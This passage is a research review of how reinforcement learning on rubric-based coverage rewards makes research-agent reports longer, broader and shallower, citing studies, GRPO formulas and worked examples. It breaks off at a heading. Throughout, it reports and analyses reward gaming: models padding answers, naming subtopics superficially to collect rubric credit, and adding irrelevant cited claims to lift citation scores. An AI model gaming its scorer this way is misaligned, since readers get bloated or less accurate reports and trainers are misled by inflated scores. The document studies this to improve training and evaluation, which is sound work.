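# Length growth and shallow coverage in research reports trained on coverage rewards

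## How research reports are scored and how models are trained on the score

A research agent is a language model that plans an inquiry, finds and reads web pages, and writes a report with citations. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, the answers are scored, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A report usually scores higher when it covers more points from a prepared list. Models trained on such scores tend to write longer answers that touch more subtopics and say less about each, often with more headings and bullet points. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the choice of remedy depends on it.

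### What a research agent produces

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly released agent that works in a loop. At each step, the model reasons about what to do next, calls a search tool, or writes its final answer, citing the passages that support individual claims. Commercial agents do the same on a larger scale. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised reports drawing on hundreds of online sources in tens of minutes.

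Report length varies a good deal between agents. On questions about scientific literature, Shao and colleagues measured an average of about 1,900 tokens (words or parts of words) for their own agent and about 6,400 for OpenAI's. On a different set of questions, *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found averages of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens for the OpenAI and Qwen agents and more than 9,000 for Google's Gemini.

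There is no answer key for a research report. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts research tasks with a question about which material has a particular band gap and dislocation density, whose only answer is gallium nitride. If a town council asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, two excellent reports could select different evidence, order it differently and even reach opposite recommendations. *RubricEM* (2026) adds that the intermediate steps are as hard to check automatically as the finished report, so a trainer cannot easily reward a good search either.

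### Rubrics, judges and the coverage reward

The usual substitute for an answer key is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one question. Each criterion is a single checkable item, such as "compares the purchase price of electric and diesel buses". A second language model, the judge, reads the report and decides whether it meets each criterion. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) confirms that the company trained its commercial agent partly this way, using a model to grade some tasks against known answers and more open-ended ones against rubrics.

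The benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built gives an idea of the detail involved. It has 101 research tasks, each with 20 to 43 criteria that human experts wrote and reviewed. Weights run from −5 to +5. A criterion at +4 or +5 describes something without which the report fails, and one at +1 describes a pleasant extra. Negative weights attach to faults such as factual errors, irrelevance or verbosity. The judge returns 1 for a criterion that the report satisfies, 0.5 for one that it partly satisfies and 0 otherwise. The score is then

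$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is the judge's verdict. The numerator adds up the weights that the report has earned, minus any penalties. The denominator is the total positive weight, the most that any report could earn. Suppose a small rubric has three desirable items with weights 5, 3 and 2 and one fault with weight −2. A report that satisfies the first item, half satisfies the second, misses the third and commits the fault scores (5 + 1.5 + 0 − 2) / 10, or 0.45.

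Shao and colleagues use the same formula as a training score and compute it from the final answer alone, ignoring the searching and reasoning that came before. A training score like this, which rises with the share of listed points an answer contains, is a coverage reward. It is also an additive reward, because it scores each criterion separately and sums the weighted results. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, call the quantity "rubric recall", after the term for the share of relevant documents that a search engine retrieves.

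The reward and the task vary between papers. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the judge grades each criterion from 0 to 4, and the weighted average makes up half of the total reward. Correct output format and citation quality contribute a fifth each, and sufficient use of search contributes the remaining tenth. *DEEPRUBRIC* and *DR Tulu* train agents to write cited reports, while Ryu and colleagues apply a coverage reward to single long answers on medical and scientific questions, which the model writes without searching. Much of the cleanest evidence on length and quality comes from such single answers, and it may not fully apply to multi-page reports.

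### From scores to training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, uses these scores to update the model. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

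Suppose four reports on the buses score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation 0.12. The best report therefore gets an advantage of about 1.6, the report at the mean gets zero, and the two weakest get about −0.8 each. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation slightly differently, which would put the top advantage at 1.4.)

In the standard form of the method, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If a report scores well because of a careful cost comparison but also contains two paragraphs of boilerplate, training reinforces both. Over many groups, the effect on habits that don't change the score roughly cancels out, because they appear about as often in low-scoring reports as in high-scoring ones, but training still reinforces any habit that raises the score even slightly on average.

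Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between scores, so a small gain can affect training as much as a large one. Scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.53, for example, produce the same four advantages as the scores above. The division therefore gives extra weight to questions on which the answers' scores differ little, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases. Once all the reports in a group cover most of a rubric, covering one more criterion can determine whether training reinforces or discourages a report.

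GRPO's normalisation also cancels some differences between reward formulas. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for each listed fault that an answer avoids, then divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Compared with penalising each fault committed, this rescales and shifts every score by the same amounts for any one question, given the same verdicts. Normalisation removes both changes, so the two formulas yield identical advantages. Listing a fault in the rubric therefore affects training in the same way whether the formula credits avoiding it or penalises committing it.

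GRPO can also lengthen answers independently of the rubric. The original version divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a poor report of 4,000 tokens is penalised half as much per token as an equally poor one of 2,000. *OR Else* (2026) credits Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, with identifying an optimisation bias that can favour longer answers. Shao and colleagues average over tokens instead of over answers. Growth in length during a GRPO run therefore does not by itself show that the coverage reward caused it.

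### Three added sentences

A small example shows the incentive at the centre of the dispute. Suppose the rubric for the bus question has ten equally weighted criteria, one for each subtopic. A report deals properly with purchase price, fuel, maintenance, winter range and depot charging, but omits the grid connection, driver training, battery disposal, resale value and noise. It meets 5 of the 10 criteria and scores 0.5.

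The model now adds one sentence on each of three missing subtopics: the grid connection, driver training and battery disposal. Suppose the judge credits each sentence with probability 0.6. Each criterion is worth 0.1, so the expected gain is 3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18, which raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.68. The chance that at least one sentence earns credit is about 94 per cent. The additions cannot lower the score, because the denominator depends on the rubric rather than the report's length and the five criteria already met stay met.

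If the model had instead used those three sentences to improve its analysis of winter range, its score would not have risen, because the report already meets that criterion. The council might well prefer the better analysis. Ryu and colleagues point out that a coverage reward does not penalise redundant, unnecessary or false content unless the rubric names that specific failure.

A negative criterion helps only if it is heavy enough. If a criterion of weight −1 penalizes passing mentions and the judge applies it every time, the three sentences still bring an expected gain of 0.08. At a weight of −2, they bring a slight expected loss.

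The 0.6 figure is an assumption, and the true probability depends on how the criteria are worded. Shao and colleagues distinguish vague criteria ("should discuss benchmarks") from ones that name the benchmarks, and warn that a model can satisfy the vague kind with a superficial mention. When a language model wrote rubrics without searching first, only 22 per cent of its criteria were specific. Specific criteria do not remove the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in an additive reward. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while naming only the general topic barely changed it. These were medical answers, but if reports follow a similar pattern, a report would gain a good deal by merely mentioning a transformer upgrade and little by saying that "the grid connection needs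 thought".

### Length, breadth and formatting

Complaints about these reports often run together three faults that need separate measurement.

Length inflation means that answers grow longer during training than the reader's question requires. The bus report could double in length by repeating the cost comparison in the introduction, body and conclusion, all in plain paragraphs and without adding a subtopic.

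Superficial breadth means naming many subtopics without the analysis that would make each useful. A 400-word report in continuous prose that gave each of the ten bus subtopics two sentences would have this flaw without being too long. The scoring guide in *CogGen* (2026), which presents a system for generating reports, counts a concise report with real insight as deep, but not a long report of surface-level facts. A failure analysis in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes one agent's work as "wide but shallow" because it covered all the requested topics without an expert's depth. Some benchmarks make this trade-off hard to see. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who draw their tasks from real requests to Perplexity's research agent, grade "breadth and depth of analysis" as a single dimension, so a gain in breadth could hide a loss of depth.

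Heavy formatting is the dense use of headings, bullet points, bold type and tables. A half-page comparison of two bus models can consist almost entirely of these, even if it covers only one subtopic and wastes no words. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* gives an example of formatting without breadth, describing output that is clear and visually organised but sacrifices comprehensive analysis.

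In practice the three often occur together, because extra subtopics add words and headings make the subtopics easy to find. But fixing one may not fix another. Under a strict word limit, the model in the bus example could make room for its three sentences by cutting part of the analysis of winter range. This would make the report shallower without making it longer. If the judge still passed the winter range criterion, the expected gain would still be 0.18.

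### Four explanations

One explanation is that longer reports meet more criteria because they contain more of what readers need. On this account, some growth in length is justified because it makes reports more complete. Even a sentence with little detail about the grid connection might save the council from an unexpected expense.

Another explanation is that judges favour length and formatting. In that case the verdicts are at fault, because a judge gives credit too readily when a point appears in a long, well-laid-out report, and the probability of 0.6 is higher than the sentences deserve.

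Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to the rubric, which lists what a report should include but leaves out most of what it should avoid. Facts and disclaimers are easy to list in advance, but the ways a report can become bloated, tangential or subtly false are not. A judge could therefore assess every criterion correctly and still reward a worse report.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead criticizes adding up scores for separate criteria, because a report that misses the decisive point can make up the lost score by meeting easy criteria. It proposes keeping the same requirements but giving credit only when a report meets every criterion in a group.

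## What happens to length and quality during training

Mahmoud and colleagues followed a language model through training on a coverage reward. The model wrote single answers to medical and scientific questions without searching. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how long the answers were, how many criteria they met and how other models rated them. Several developers of research agents have also published evidence about length, but it is much more limited.

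### Medical answers almost triple in length

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards, in separate runs on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. They used GRPO with groups of 16 answers, and a judge marked each criterion as met or unmet.

A model can learn to exploit the judge that scores it, so the researchers used three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only for evaluation, not in training. These three agreed with medical and science experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other. That comparison covered verdicts on single criteria, not preferences between whole answers.

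In the medical run with the more accurate of two training judges, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or from about 350 words to about 950. The share of the rubric that answers satisfied rose from 29.2 to 42.7 per cent. Length grew 2.8-fold and the rubric score about 1.5-fold, so answers earned about half as much credit per thousand characters at the end of training as at the start. Training limited answers to 2,000 tokens, perhaps 8,000 characters, which may have kept some of the longest from growing further.

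The same model's answers grew less on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The researchers did not use HealthBench in training. The average answer there grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, while the score rose from 0.212 to a peak of 0.314 late in the run, then slipped to 0.308 as length levelled off. Over the whole run, the score rose by 45 per cent and length by 67 per cent, so the answers were diluted much less. The questions and the scoring both differ from those used in training, and either difference could explain the gap.

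### Opposite verdicts with and without the rubric

The researchers then gave the three held-back judges pairs of answers, one from the starting model and one from the trained model, without a rubric. The judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and added an overall rating. The researchers presented each pair in both orders so a preference for whichever answer came first would cancel out.

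| Dimension | Starting model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

(The changes come from unrounded averages, so one differs slightly from the subtraction.)

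Only completeness, the dimension closest to the coverage reward, improved on the medical questions. Conciseness fell by far the most. All three judges lowered their overall ratings, by 0.74 to 1.39 points.

The same three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, and the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On 432 of the 500 medical questions, there was a majority preference both with the rubric and without it. In 304 of those cases, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. Because the judges were the same, a difference in their ability cannot explain the reversal.

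The reversal was weaker on HealthBench. Where both procedures produced a winner, the trained model won about 68 per cent of comparisons with the rubric, and the starting model won about 57 per cent without it. The two models were also closer in the science run with the same training judge. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.31, although it won just 37.6 per cent of the rubric-free comparisons.

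The judges in the rubric-free comparison were instructed to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Padding also counted against an answer twice, because the scales for conciseness and relevance both mention it. Some of the 78.4 per cent preference for the starting model may therefore reflect this guidance about length.

### More claims, including more false ones

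The factual correctness scale also depends on length, because it counts wrong claims regardless of how many correct ones surround them. An answer with one or two wrong claims gets a 5, an answer with three or four gets a 3, and an answer with five or more gets a 1. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims would rate about 5 and an answer with 30 claims about 3. The rating could therefore fall by two points as answers get longer, even if the model's error rate stays the same.

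Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 medical questions at eight points in training and checked how many were wrong. Both the total number of claims and the number of wrong claims rose.

Comparing these counts with rubric scores across questions can mislead, because answers to hard questions meet few criteria and contain many errors. Suppose that on an easy question, training raises the rubric score from 50 to 70 per cent and the number of false claims from one to two. On a hard question, it raises the score from 20 to 40 per cent and the number of false claims from four to five. Scores and errors rise together on each question, but if a researcher pools all four answers, higher scores appear to go with fewer errors.

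The remedy is to compare each answer only with other answers to the same question. For question $i$ at training checkpoint $t$, the researchers replaced every measurement $x_{i,t}$ with

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is that question's average over all checkpoints. In the example, this leaves rubric scores of −10 and +10 and false-claim counts of −0.5 and +0.5 for both questions, and the misleading pattern disappears.

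Measured this way, the rubric score correlated with the number of claims (0.42) and more weakly with the number of incorrect claims (0.18). Its correlation with the error rate, the share of claims that are wrong, was close to zero. So answers that met more criteria contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims. HealthBench showed the same pattern with weaker correlations (0.15 and 0.04).

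The rubric score also rose with length (correlation 0.51). The correlation was due to presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, since absence criteria showed almost no relationship with length.

These correlations do not show that the rubric caused the extra claims, because any two quantities that both rise during a training run will tend to correlate within each question, whatever the reason. The researchers acknowledge this. They also ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

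### A penalty for leaving things out

Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing cause and effect in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, because they changed the reward and repeated the training. Their experiment used structured checklists, not prose. One model looks at a chest X-ray and fills in a checklist of up to 12 possible findings, such as fluid around the lung, with a short note on each. A second model, which doesn't see the X-ray, decides whether the checklist supports a sentence from a radiology report. The checklist earns a reward of 1 if this verdict agrees with a label extracted from the original report and 0 otherwise, with no separate penalty for omitting a finding.

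Under this reward, length did not change in a consistent direction. In two of the three runs, the checklists grew from 422 and 411 tokens to about 498 and 597. In the other run, they shrank to 167 tokens and then grew back to 414.

The researchers then did three more training runs with a penalty for omissions, equal to a quarter of the fraction of findings left out. A checklist that skipped six of the 12 findings would lose 0.125. This time the checklists grew longer in every run, to averages of 511, 608 and 687 tokens, and every checklist written for the validation images covered all 12 findings.

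The researchers detected no improvement in how well the complete checklists distinguished X-rays with a finding from X-rays without it. The effect on false alarms (rejections of sentences that agree with the label) depended on the checking method. Compared with the runs without the penalty, the change during training was 5.5 percentage points lower when measured by the judge used in training and 3.5 points higher when measured by a simple rule-based check.

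Some of the added length probably went into longer notes. The unpenalised run that ended at 597 tokens already listed 11.9 of the 12 findings on average, so it had almost no findings left to add. Yet one of the penalised runs ended 90 tokens longer. With three runs of each kind, chance could also explain part of that difference.

The model in this experiment had the 12 findings in advance and could stop once it had covered them. A research agent normally writes without access to its rubric, so it cannot determine when adding more subtopics would no longer earn credit.

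### Length in research agents

Shao and colleagues published curves for the whole training run of their agent, DR Tulu. Output length and the average number of searches both fall at first and later rise. But the length curve counts all of the agent's working text, including search results. When the team accidentally ran out of search credits partway through, output length dropped along with the reward. The curve therefore cannot show whether the reports themselves grew.

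The authors describe a form of padding that they wanted training to suppress. A model could write an overly long paragraph to collect rubric points, then add irrelevant statements with citations to raise its separate citation score. The authors do not say how often this happened.

They measured the length of finished reports from several more systems available in late 2025, using a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. The table lists those lengths with the benchmark's rubric scores, which measure coverage.

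| System | Average length (tokens) | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6,445 | 91.5 |
| WebThinker-32B, report mode | 4,417 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5 with search | 2,359 | 92.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 2,139 | 89.5 |
| DR Tulu after training | 1,889 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 1,311 | 83.1 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 1,250 | 78.6 |

Training on a coverage reward does not have to produce very long reports. After 1,900 steps of this training, DR Tulu's reports were less than a third as long as OpenAI's and scored only two points lower on the rubric. They also cited sources more often, about once every 53 tokens compared with once every 81 for OpenAI's.

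Across these systems, the rubric score rises steeply with length up to about 1,900 tokens and then barely changes. This is only a rough guide to the effect of extra length, because the systems use different underlying models and workflows. WebThinker, for example, averages 92 tokens in its default mode and more than 4,400 in report mode, where it drafts and edits in several rounds.

The table gives DR Tulu's length only after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether training lengthened or shortened the reports. Shao and colleagues compared quality before and after training. On DeepResearchBench, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, scores rose by 5.4 points for comprehensiveness, 6.5 for depth and 1.8 for readability. Zhu and colleagues found similar gains for their agent, of 7.9, 5.8 and 2.4 points respectively. They report benchmark scores, training steps and costs, but no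 curve of report length.

These gains do not necessarily contradict the medical results, where completeness rose and almost everything else fell, because the two evaluations measure quality differently. DeepResearchBench has no separate score for conciseness, which fell most in the medical answers, so a report could grow longer than its reader needs and still gain on comprehensiveness and depth. The benchmark's judge also uses criteria generated for each task and scores each report relative to a reference report, so its scores are not comparable to those of a judge with no rubric.

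The improvement also depended on the rubrics. Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version for 500 steps on criteria that a language model had written without searching. Its score on the scientific-literature benchmark rose by 9.8 points, but its scores on the three other benchmarks, including HealthBench and DeepResearchBench, fell by between 1.8 and 4.6 points. The researchers noted more generally that a higher reward during training did not always mean better results afterwards.

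Zhu and colleagues give an example of superficial breadth. The task was to summarize AI investment by the major consulting firms, covering products, clients, strategy, talent and future trends. DR Tulu listed firms and gathered facts about each, which Zhu and colleagues call a "broad inventory". Their own agent began with a pattern across the industry and then sorted the firms into roles, such as platform builders and large-scale adopters. It scored 47.6 for depth and 47.1 for comprehensiveness, against 33.8 and 24.7 for DR Tulu. DR Tulu reported that it had failed to retrieve several important items, which may partly explain its lower comprehensiveness score. Both agents were trained on additive coverage rewards, so such rewards do not always produce an inventory. However, this is a single case chosen by the developers of the better-scoring agent.

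High coverage and weak presentation also appear together in a larger system. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) compares the team's agent with three commercial rivals. On DeepResearchBench, the agent scored highest for comprehensiveness and insight but came third for readability. On the team's own benchmark, it tied with ChatGPT's research agent on content, at 87.1, but scored 53.0 to the ChatGPT agent's 74.6 on presentation, which covers organisation and clarity.

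Training may have little to do with that gap. In LongCat's workflow, separate agents research and write the sections in parallel, and the system then joins the drafts, including overlapping material, before editors revise them. Repetition could easily arise when the drafts are joined. The team warns that citation counts depend on length and should be reported alongside it, but the paper's main text gives no report lengths.

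### How the optimiser treats long answers

Part of any growth in length could come from GRPO's division by answer length. Leaving out the terms that keep each update small, the original version maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}A_i\,\ell_{i,t}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $L_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, $A_i$ is its advantage and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the log-probability that the model gives to token $t$. Each token therefore carries a weight of $A_i/(G L_i)$. Token-level averaging replaces this with

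$$\frac{1}{\sum_j L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}A_i\,\ell_{i,t}$$

so that tokens from answers with the same advantage carry the same weight, whatever the answers' lengths.

Suppose two of four reports score 0.8 and two score 0.4, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1. In each pair, one report is 1,000 tokens long and the other is 3,000.

| Report | Weight per 1,000 tokens, averaging by answer | Weight per 1,000 tokens, averaging by token |
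|---|---|---|
| Good, short | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Good, long | +0.083 | +0.125 |
| Poor, short | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Poor, long | −0.083 | −0.125 |

If the poor answers in a group tend to be long, the original GRPO penalizes them too weakly, so training is slow to reduce rambling. Dr. GRPO corrects this bias.

Dividing by length also weakens the reinforcement of long good reports. Under a coverage reward, long reports will often be the good ones because they meet more criteria. The division would then slow the growth in length, and token-level averaging would remove that slowing effect. Whether dividing by length slows or speeds up length growth thus depends on whether long answers mostly score above or below their group's average. This conclusion follows from the formulas alone, as neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues compared the two versions while keeping the reward fixed.

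Some indirect evidence suggests that the optimiser is not the only cause of the length growth. Mahmoud and colleagues varied the training judge but used identical optimiser settings in all their main runs, though they do not specify how their version averages over tokens. Medical answers grew 2.8-fold with the more accurate judge and 4.1-fold with the less accurate one, and science answers grew 1.6-fold and 2.4-fold respectively. Since the optimiser was the same, the difference within each subject must come from the judges' scores, unless it is chance variation between single runs. The optimiser could still have contributed to the growth that all the runs share.

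## The view that long reports score well because they contain more

If longer reports score higher because they contain more of what readers need, developers should not limit length and should focus on writing good criteria. The evidence comes mostly from comparisons of finished reports, and partly from studies of which answers and reports people prefer.

### The case for long reports

A report that combines many sources needs space to state what each one found, explain where they disagree and cite them. There can be a lot to include. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built the 144 research questions in *DRBench Pro* from linked Wikipedia articles and turned each link between two topics into a criterion. This produced 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per question, so a 1,200-word report would have about four words for each.

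Agents also leave out much of what they find. For 24 of these questions, Huang and colleagues compared the material that seven agents retrieved with the reports they then wrote. The reports failed to fully cover 47 per cent of the points that the retrieved material had fully covered. The reports omitted details most often. Depending on the agent, they kept 66 to 90 per cent of the points one link away from the main topic, but only 16 to 46 per cent of those three links away.

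Qwen3.8 Max wrote the longest reports of the seven models and kept the most (66 per cent). But Gemma 4 31B, which wrote the shortest, kept 51 per cent, while Qwen3.7 Plus wrote somewhat longer reports and kept only 36 per cent, so lack of space is not the only reason models leave material out. Writing a report also involves leaving things out, and these figures don't show that a reader would have missed the omitted material.

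A second argument is that style alone rarely satisfies a checklist. Confident prose and tidy headings may sway someone who gives an overall impression of a report. They have less influence on a criterion such as "gives the purchase price of both kinds of bus", because the grader only has to check whether the prices are there. Sharma and colleagues make this argument for their own benchmark, but concede that checklists only partly reduce the bias towards length.

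In *DRBench Pro*, for example, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research wrote a history of roguelikes, a genre of dungeon-exploration games, with a section on randomly generated levels. The judge still withheld credit for a criterion on that subject, which required the report to explain that games could build very large worlds from predefined seed values. The section's general discussion did not meet the criterion, although a bare mention of seed values might have.

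Finally, some readers want breadth. Sharma and colleagues class 13 of their 101 tasks as high in breadth, meaning that a good answer must draw on more than five sources or on clearly separate fields. Their example is a request to analyse the environmental, economic and political factors affecting renewable energy in Asia. A report that covered only the economics, even in depth, would not answer that request.

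Readers may also need points they did not think to request. Someone who asks for an explanation of a medical treatment would probably want to know its side effects. Sharma and colleagues call these implicit requirements. They found that implicit requirements and connecting information across sources together accounted for 45 to 50 per cent of the criteria that commercial agents missed. Extra length could help a report cover unrequested points, but it would help less with connecting sources, which requires an integrated conclusion and not just more facts. The argument for breadth also does not apply to every question, since 36 of the 101 tasks involve a single topic that one main source could settle.

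### Length and expert-written criteria

Sharma and colleagues measured the length of the reports that three commercial agents wrote for all 101 tasks.

| Agent | Average words | Shortest and longest report | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7,519 | 2,909 – 14,640 | 67.7% |
| ChatGPT | 6,270 | 1,328 – 18,824 | 66.4% |
| Perplexity | 1,829 | 128 – 7,352 | 56.6% |

The three agents rank in the same order by length and by score, but with so few agents that could easily be a coincidence. Correlations within each agent's own reports are more informative. For Gemini and ChatGPT, the correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 in the main analysis and 0.20 to 0.28 in the appendix. It was lower for Perplexity. A correlation of 0.28 means length accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in scores, so other factors explain most of the difference between good and poor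 reports.

The paper concludes that longer reports often do better because they cover more criteria, "not necessarily because evaluators prefer verbosity". It attributes the correlation between length and score at least partly to real information, but acknowledges that a preference for length could affect even supposedly objective checks. It says that telling the two explanations apart would require varying a report's length while keeping its information constant.

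These correlations cannot isolate the effect of length, because each one compares an agent's long reports on some tasks with its short reports on others, and the tasks differ in other ways too. An agent whose searches fail may write a short report that also misses many criteria, and the failed searches would then explain both. Differences between tasks could also hide part of a real benefit from length. Agents scored worse on tasks that needed many dependent steps of reasoning, and those tasks may also have drawn longer reports.

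Gemini wrote about four times as many words as Perplexity but scored only about a fifth higher, so Perplexity's score per thousand words was over three times as high. Some decline with length is natural, because a sensible writer puts the most important points first, and later points can be worth including even if they add less to the score. But the comparison suggests that longer reports contain more information in total and less per page, which doesn't fit well with the paper's description of them as denser in information.

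Long reports also contain more errors in total, at least in their citations. Sharma and colleagues reported 111 citations for Gemini with 81 per cent accuracy, and 31 for Perplexity with 90 per cent accuracy. Gemini therefore had about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones, while Perplexity had about 28 and 3. A reader who wants every relevant source would prefer Gemini's report, but one who has to check each citation before relying on it might not. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical answers, where those with more claims also had more false ones.

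### Almost no link on another benchmark

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between length and quality in *DEER*. They had 16 systems write a report on each of 50 expert-level tasks, 800 reports in all. The correlation between word count and average quality score was −0.02. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of lengths and scores, was 0.10.

An average near zero could hide some tasks that favour long reports and others that favour short ones, so the researchers also calculated the correlation for each task. It was between −0.2 and 0.2 in 36 of the 50 tasks, higher in ten and lower in four. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 16 reports, but there is no sign of two large opposing groups.

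If long reports score well because they contain more, why did length not help here? The scoring provides much of the answer. The judge applies the same 101 items to every report, with experts' notes on what each task requires. Of these, 66 items concern coverage and 35 concern quality, and the judge marks each from 1 to 10. Where a criterion has both kinds of item, its score is

$$S = \frac{S_C + S_Q}{2}$$

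where $S_C$ is the average mark for coverage and $S_Q$ the average mark for quality. The quality mark depends only on how well the report handles what it does include.

Suppose the bus report is marked 5 for coverage and 7 for quality. The agent then adds several thin subtopics, which raise coverage to 6 and lower quality to 6. The report is now longer and covers more, but its score is still 6. Under a coverage reward, the same additions would have raised the score. The near-zero correlation is therefore compatible with longer reports covering more but handling their material less well. Han and colleagues do not report separate correlations for coverage and quality, which would show whether this happened.

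The coverage marks follow a stricter rule than a coverage reward does. Under the judge's instructions, a single gap in the core content rules out a mark of 7 or more, and several such gaps rule out a mark of 5 or more. A bus report that omitted the purchase price could not make up for it with sentences on noise and resale value.

The length test, which covered five dimensions of report quality, also left out the amount of supporting information, where length would probably help most. Han and colleagues score that amount separately, partly by counting. For full marks on those counts, a report needs 136 valid claims, 91 citations that support their claims and 37 supporting references. A short report could hardly reach these numbers.

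Another difference is that Sharma and colleagues compared reports by the same agent on different tasks, while Han and colleagues mostly compared different systems on the same task. In the second comparison, differences between systems can hide the effect of length. Models that reasoned without searching the web outscored research agents on report quality. For example, GPT-5.2 without search scored 6.2 for analysis, while OpenAI's research agent scored 5.3. If the research agents also wrote longer reports, their weaker analysis would lower the correlation even if each system's own longer reports were better.

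The result still counts against a simple version of the view. Longer reports did not score better overall, even though the tasks were demanding, important points were easy to omit, and about two-thirds of the items concerned coverage.

### The argument against equal lengths

Having every agent write the same number of words would remove the effect of length, but Huang and colleagues object that it would also change what the benchmark measures. More facts can require more space, so a fixed length also tests how well an agent compresses its material and chooses what to drop. Suppose one agent has found 200 relevant facts about electric buses and another has found 100. If the limit leaves room for only 80, the two reports could score the same, and the scores wouldn't reflect the difference in research. The main results in *DRBench Pro* therefore come from reports whose length each agent chose.

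Those results show that length and coverage are only loosely connected. The scores combine breadth (how many major directions a report covers) with depth (how far it follows a chain of related facts).

| Agent | Average words | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 8,987 | 46.1% |
| o3 Deep Research | 5,298 | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5,273 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4,447 | 47.8% |
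| Qwen Deep Research | 4,076 | 35.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 1,732 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1,523 | 45.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 630 | 32.0% |

Grok 4.5 covered more than Perplexity's agent in less than a fifth of the words. Across all 16 agents, the correlation between average length and average coverage is about 0.4, but that figure combines two very different groups. Seven are language models that Huang and colleagues ran with the same search tool, workflow and budget. These models' reports averaged between 630 and 2,300 words, and the correlation among them is about 0.96. Among the other nine agents, whose reports averaged between 1,500 and 9,000 words, it is only about 0.15.

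One interpretation is that content needs more space only up to a point, and that a typical commercial report is well past that point. The systems that Shao and colleagues compared show a similar levelling off, at about 1,900 tokens.

The correlation of 0.96 could also reflect differences in ability. Suppose a strong model finds 30 relevant facts and writes 3,000 words, while a weak one finds 15 and writes 1,500. Length and coverage rise together, but writing another 1,500 words would not help the weak model include the facts it missed. Length and ability may both contribute, since the gaps between the seven models narrowed but did not close when the researchers asked each for about 1,200 words.

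An individual report can be longer than another and still score lower. On a question about the cultural history of Horn & Hardart, an American chain of self-service restaurants, GLM 5.2 retrieved 112 Wikipedia pages and wrote a 2,214-word report that scored 29.2 per cent for coverage. DeepSeek V4 Flash retrieved 43 pages, and its 1,372-word report scored 45.5 per cent. Part of GLM's work had gone into returning to the same sources and expanding on the background.

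The objection to equal lengths is sound if the aim is to measure how much an agent has found out. But readers have limited time, and they also want the agent to select what matters. A benchmark that doesn't penalize length leaves that skill largely untested. One question in *DRBench Pro*, for example, asks for an account of the British entertainment executive Lew Grade that explains the bigger picture "rather than just listing his projects". The criteria, which the agents never see, are individual relationships drawn from Wikipedia, and a report that met all of them would look much like a list.

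### What readers prefer

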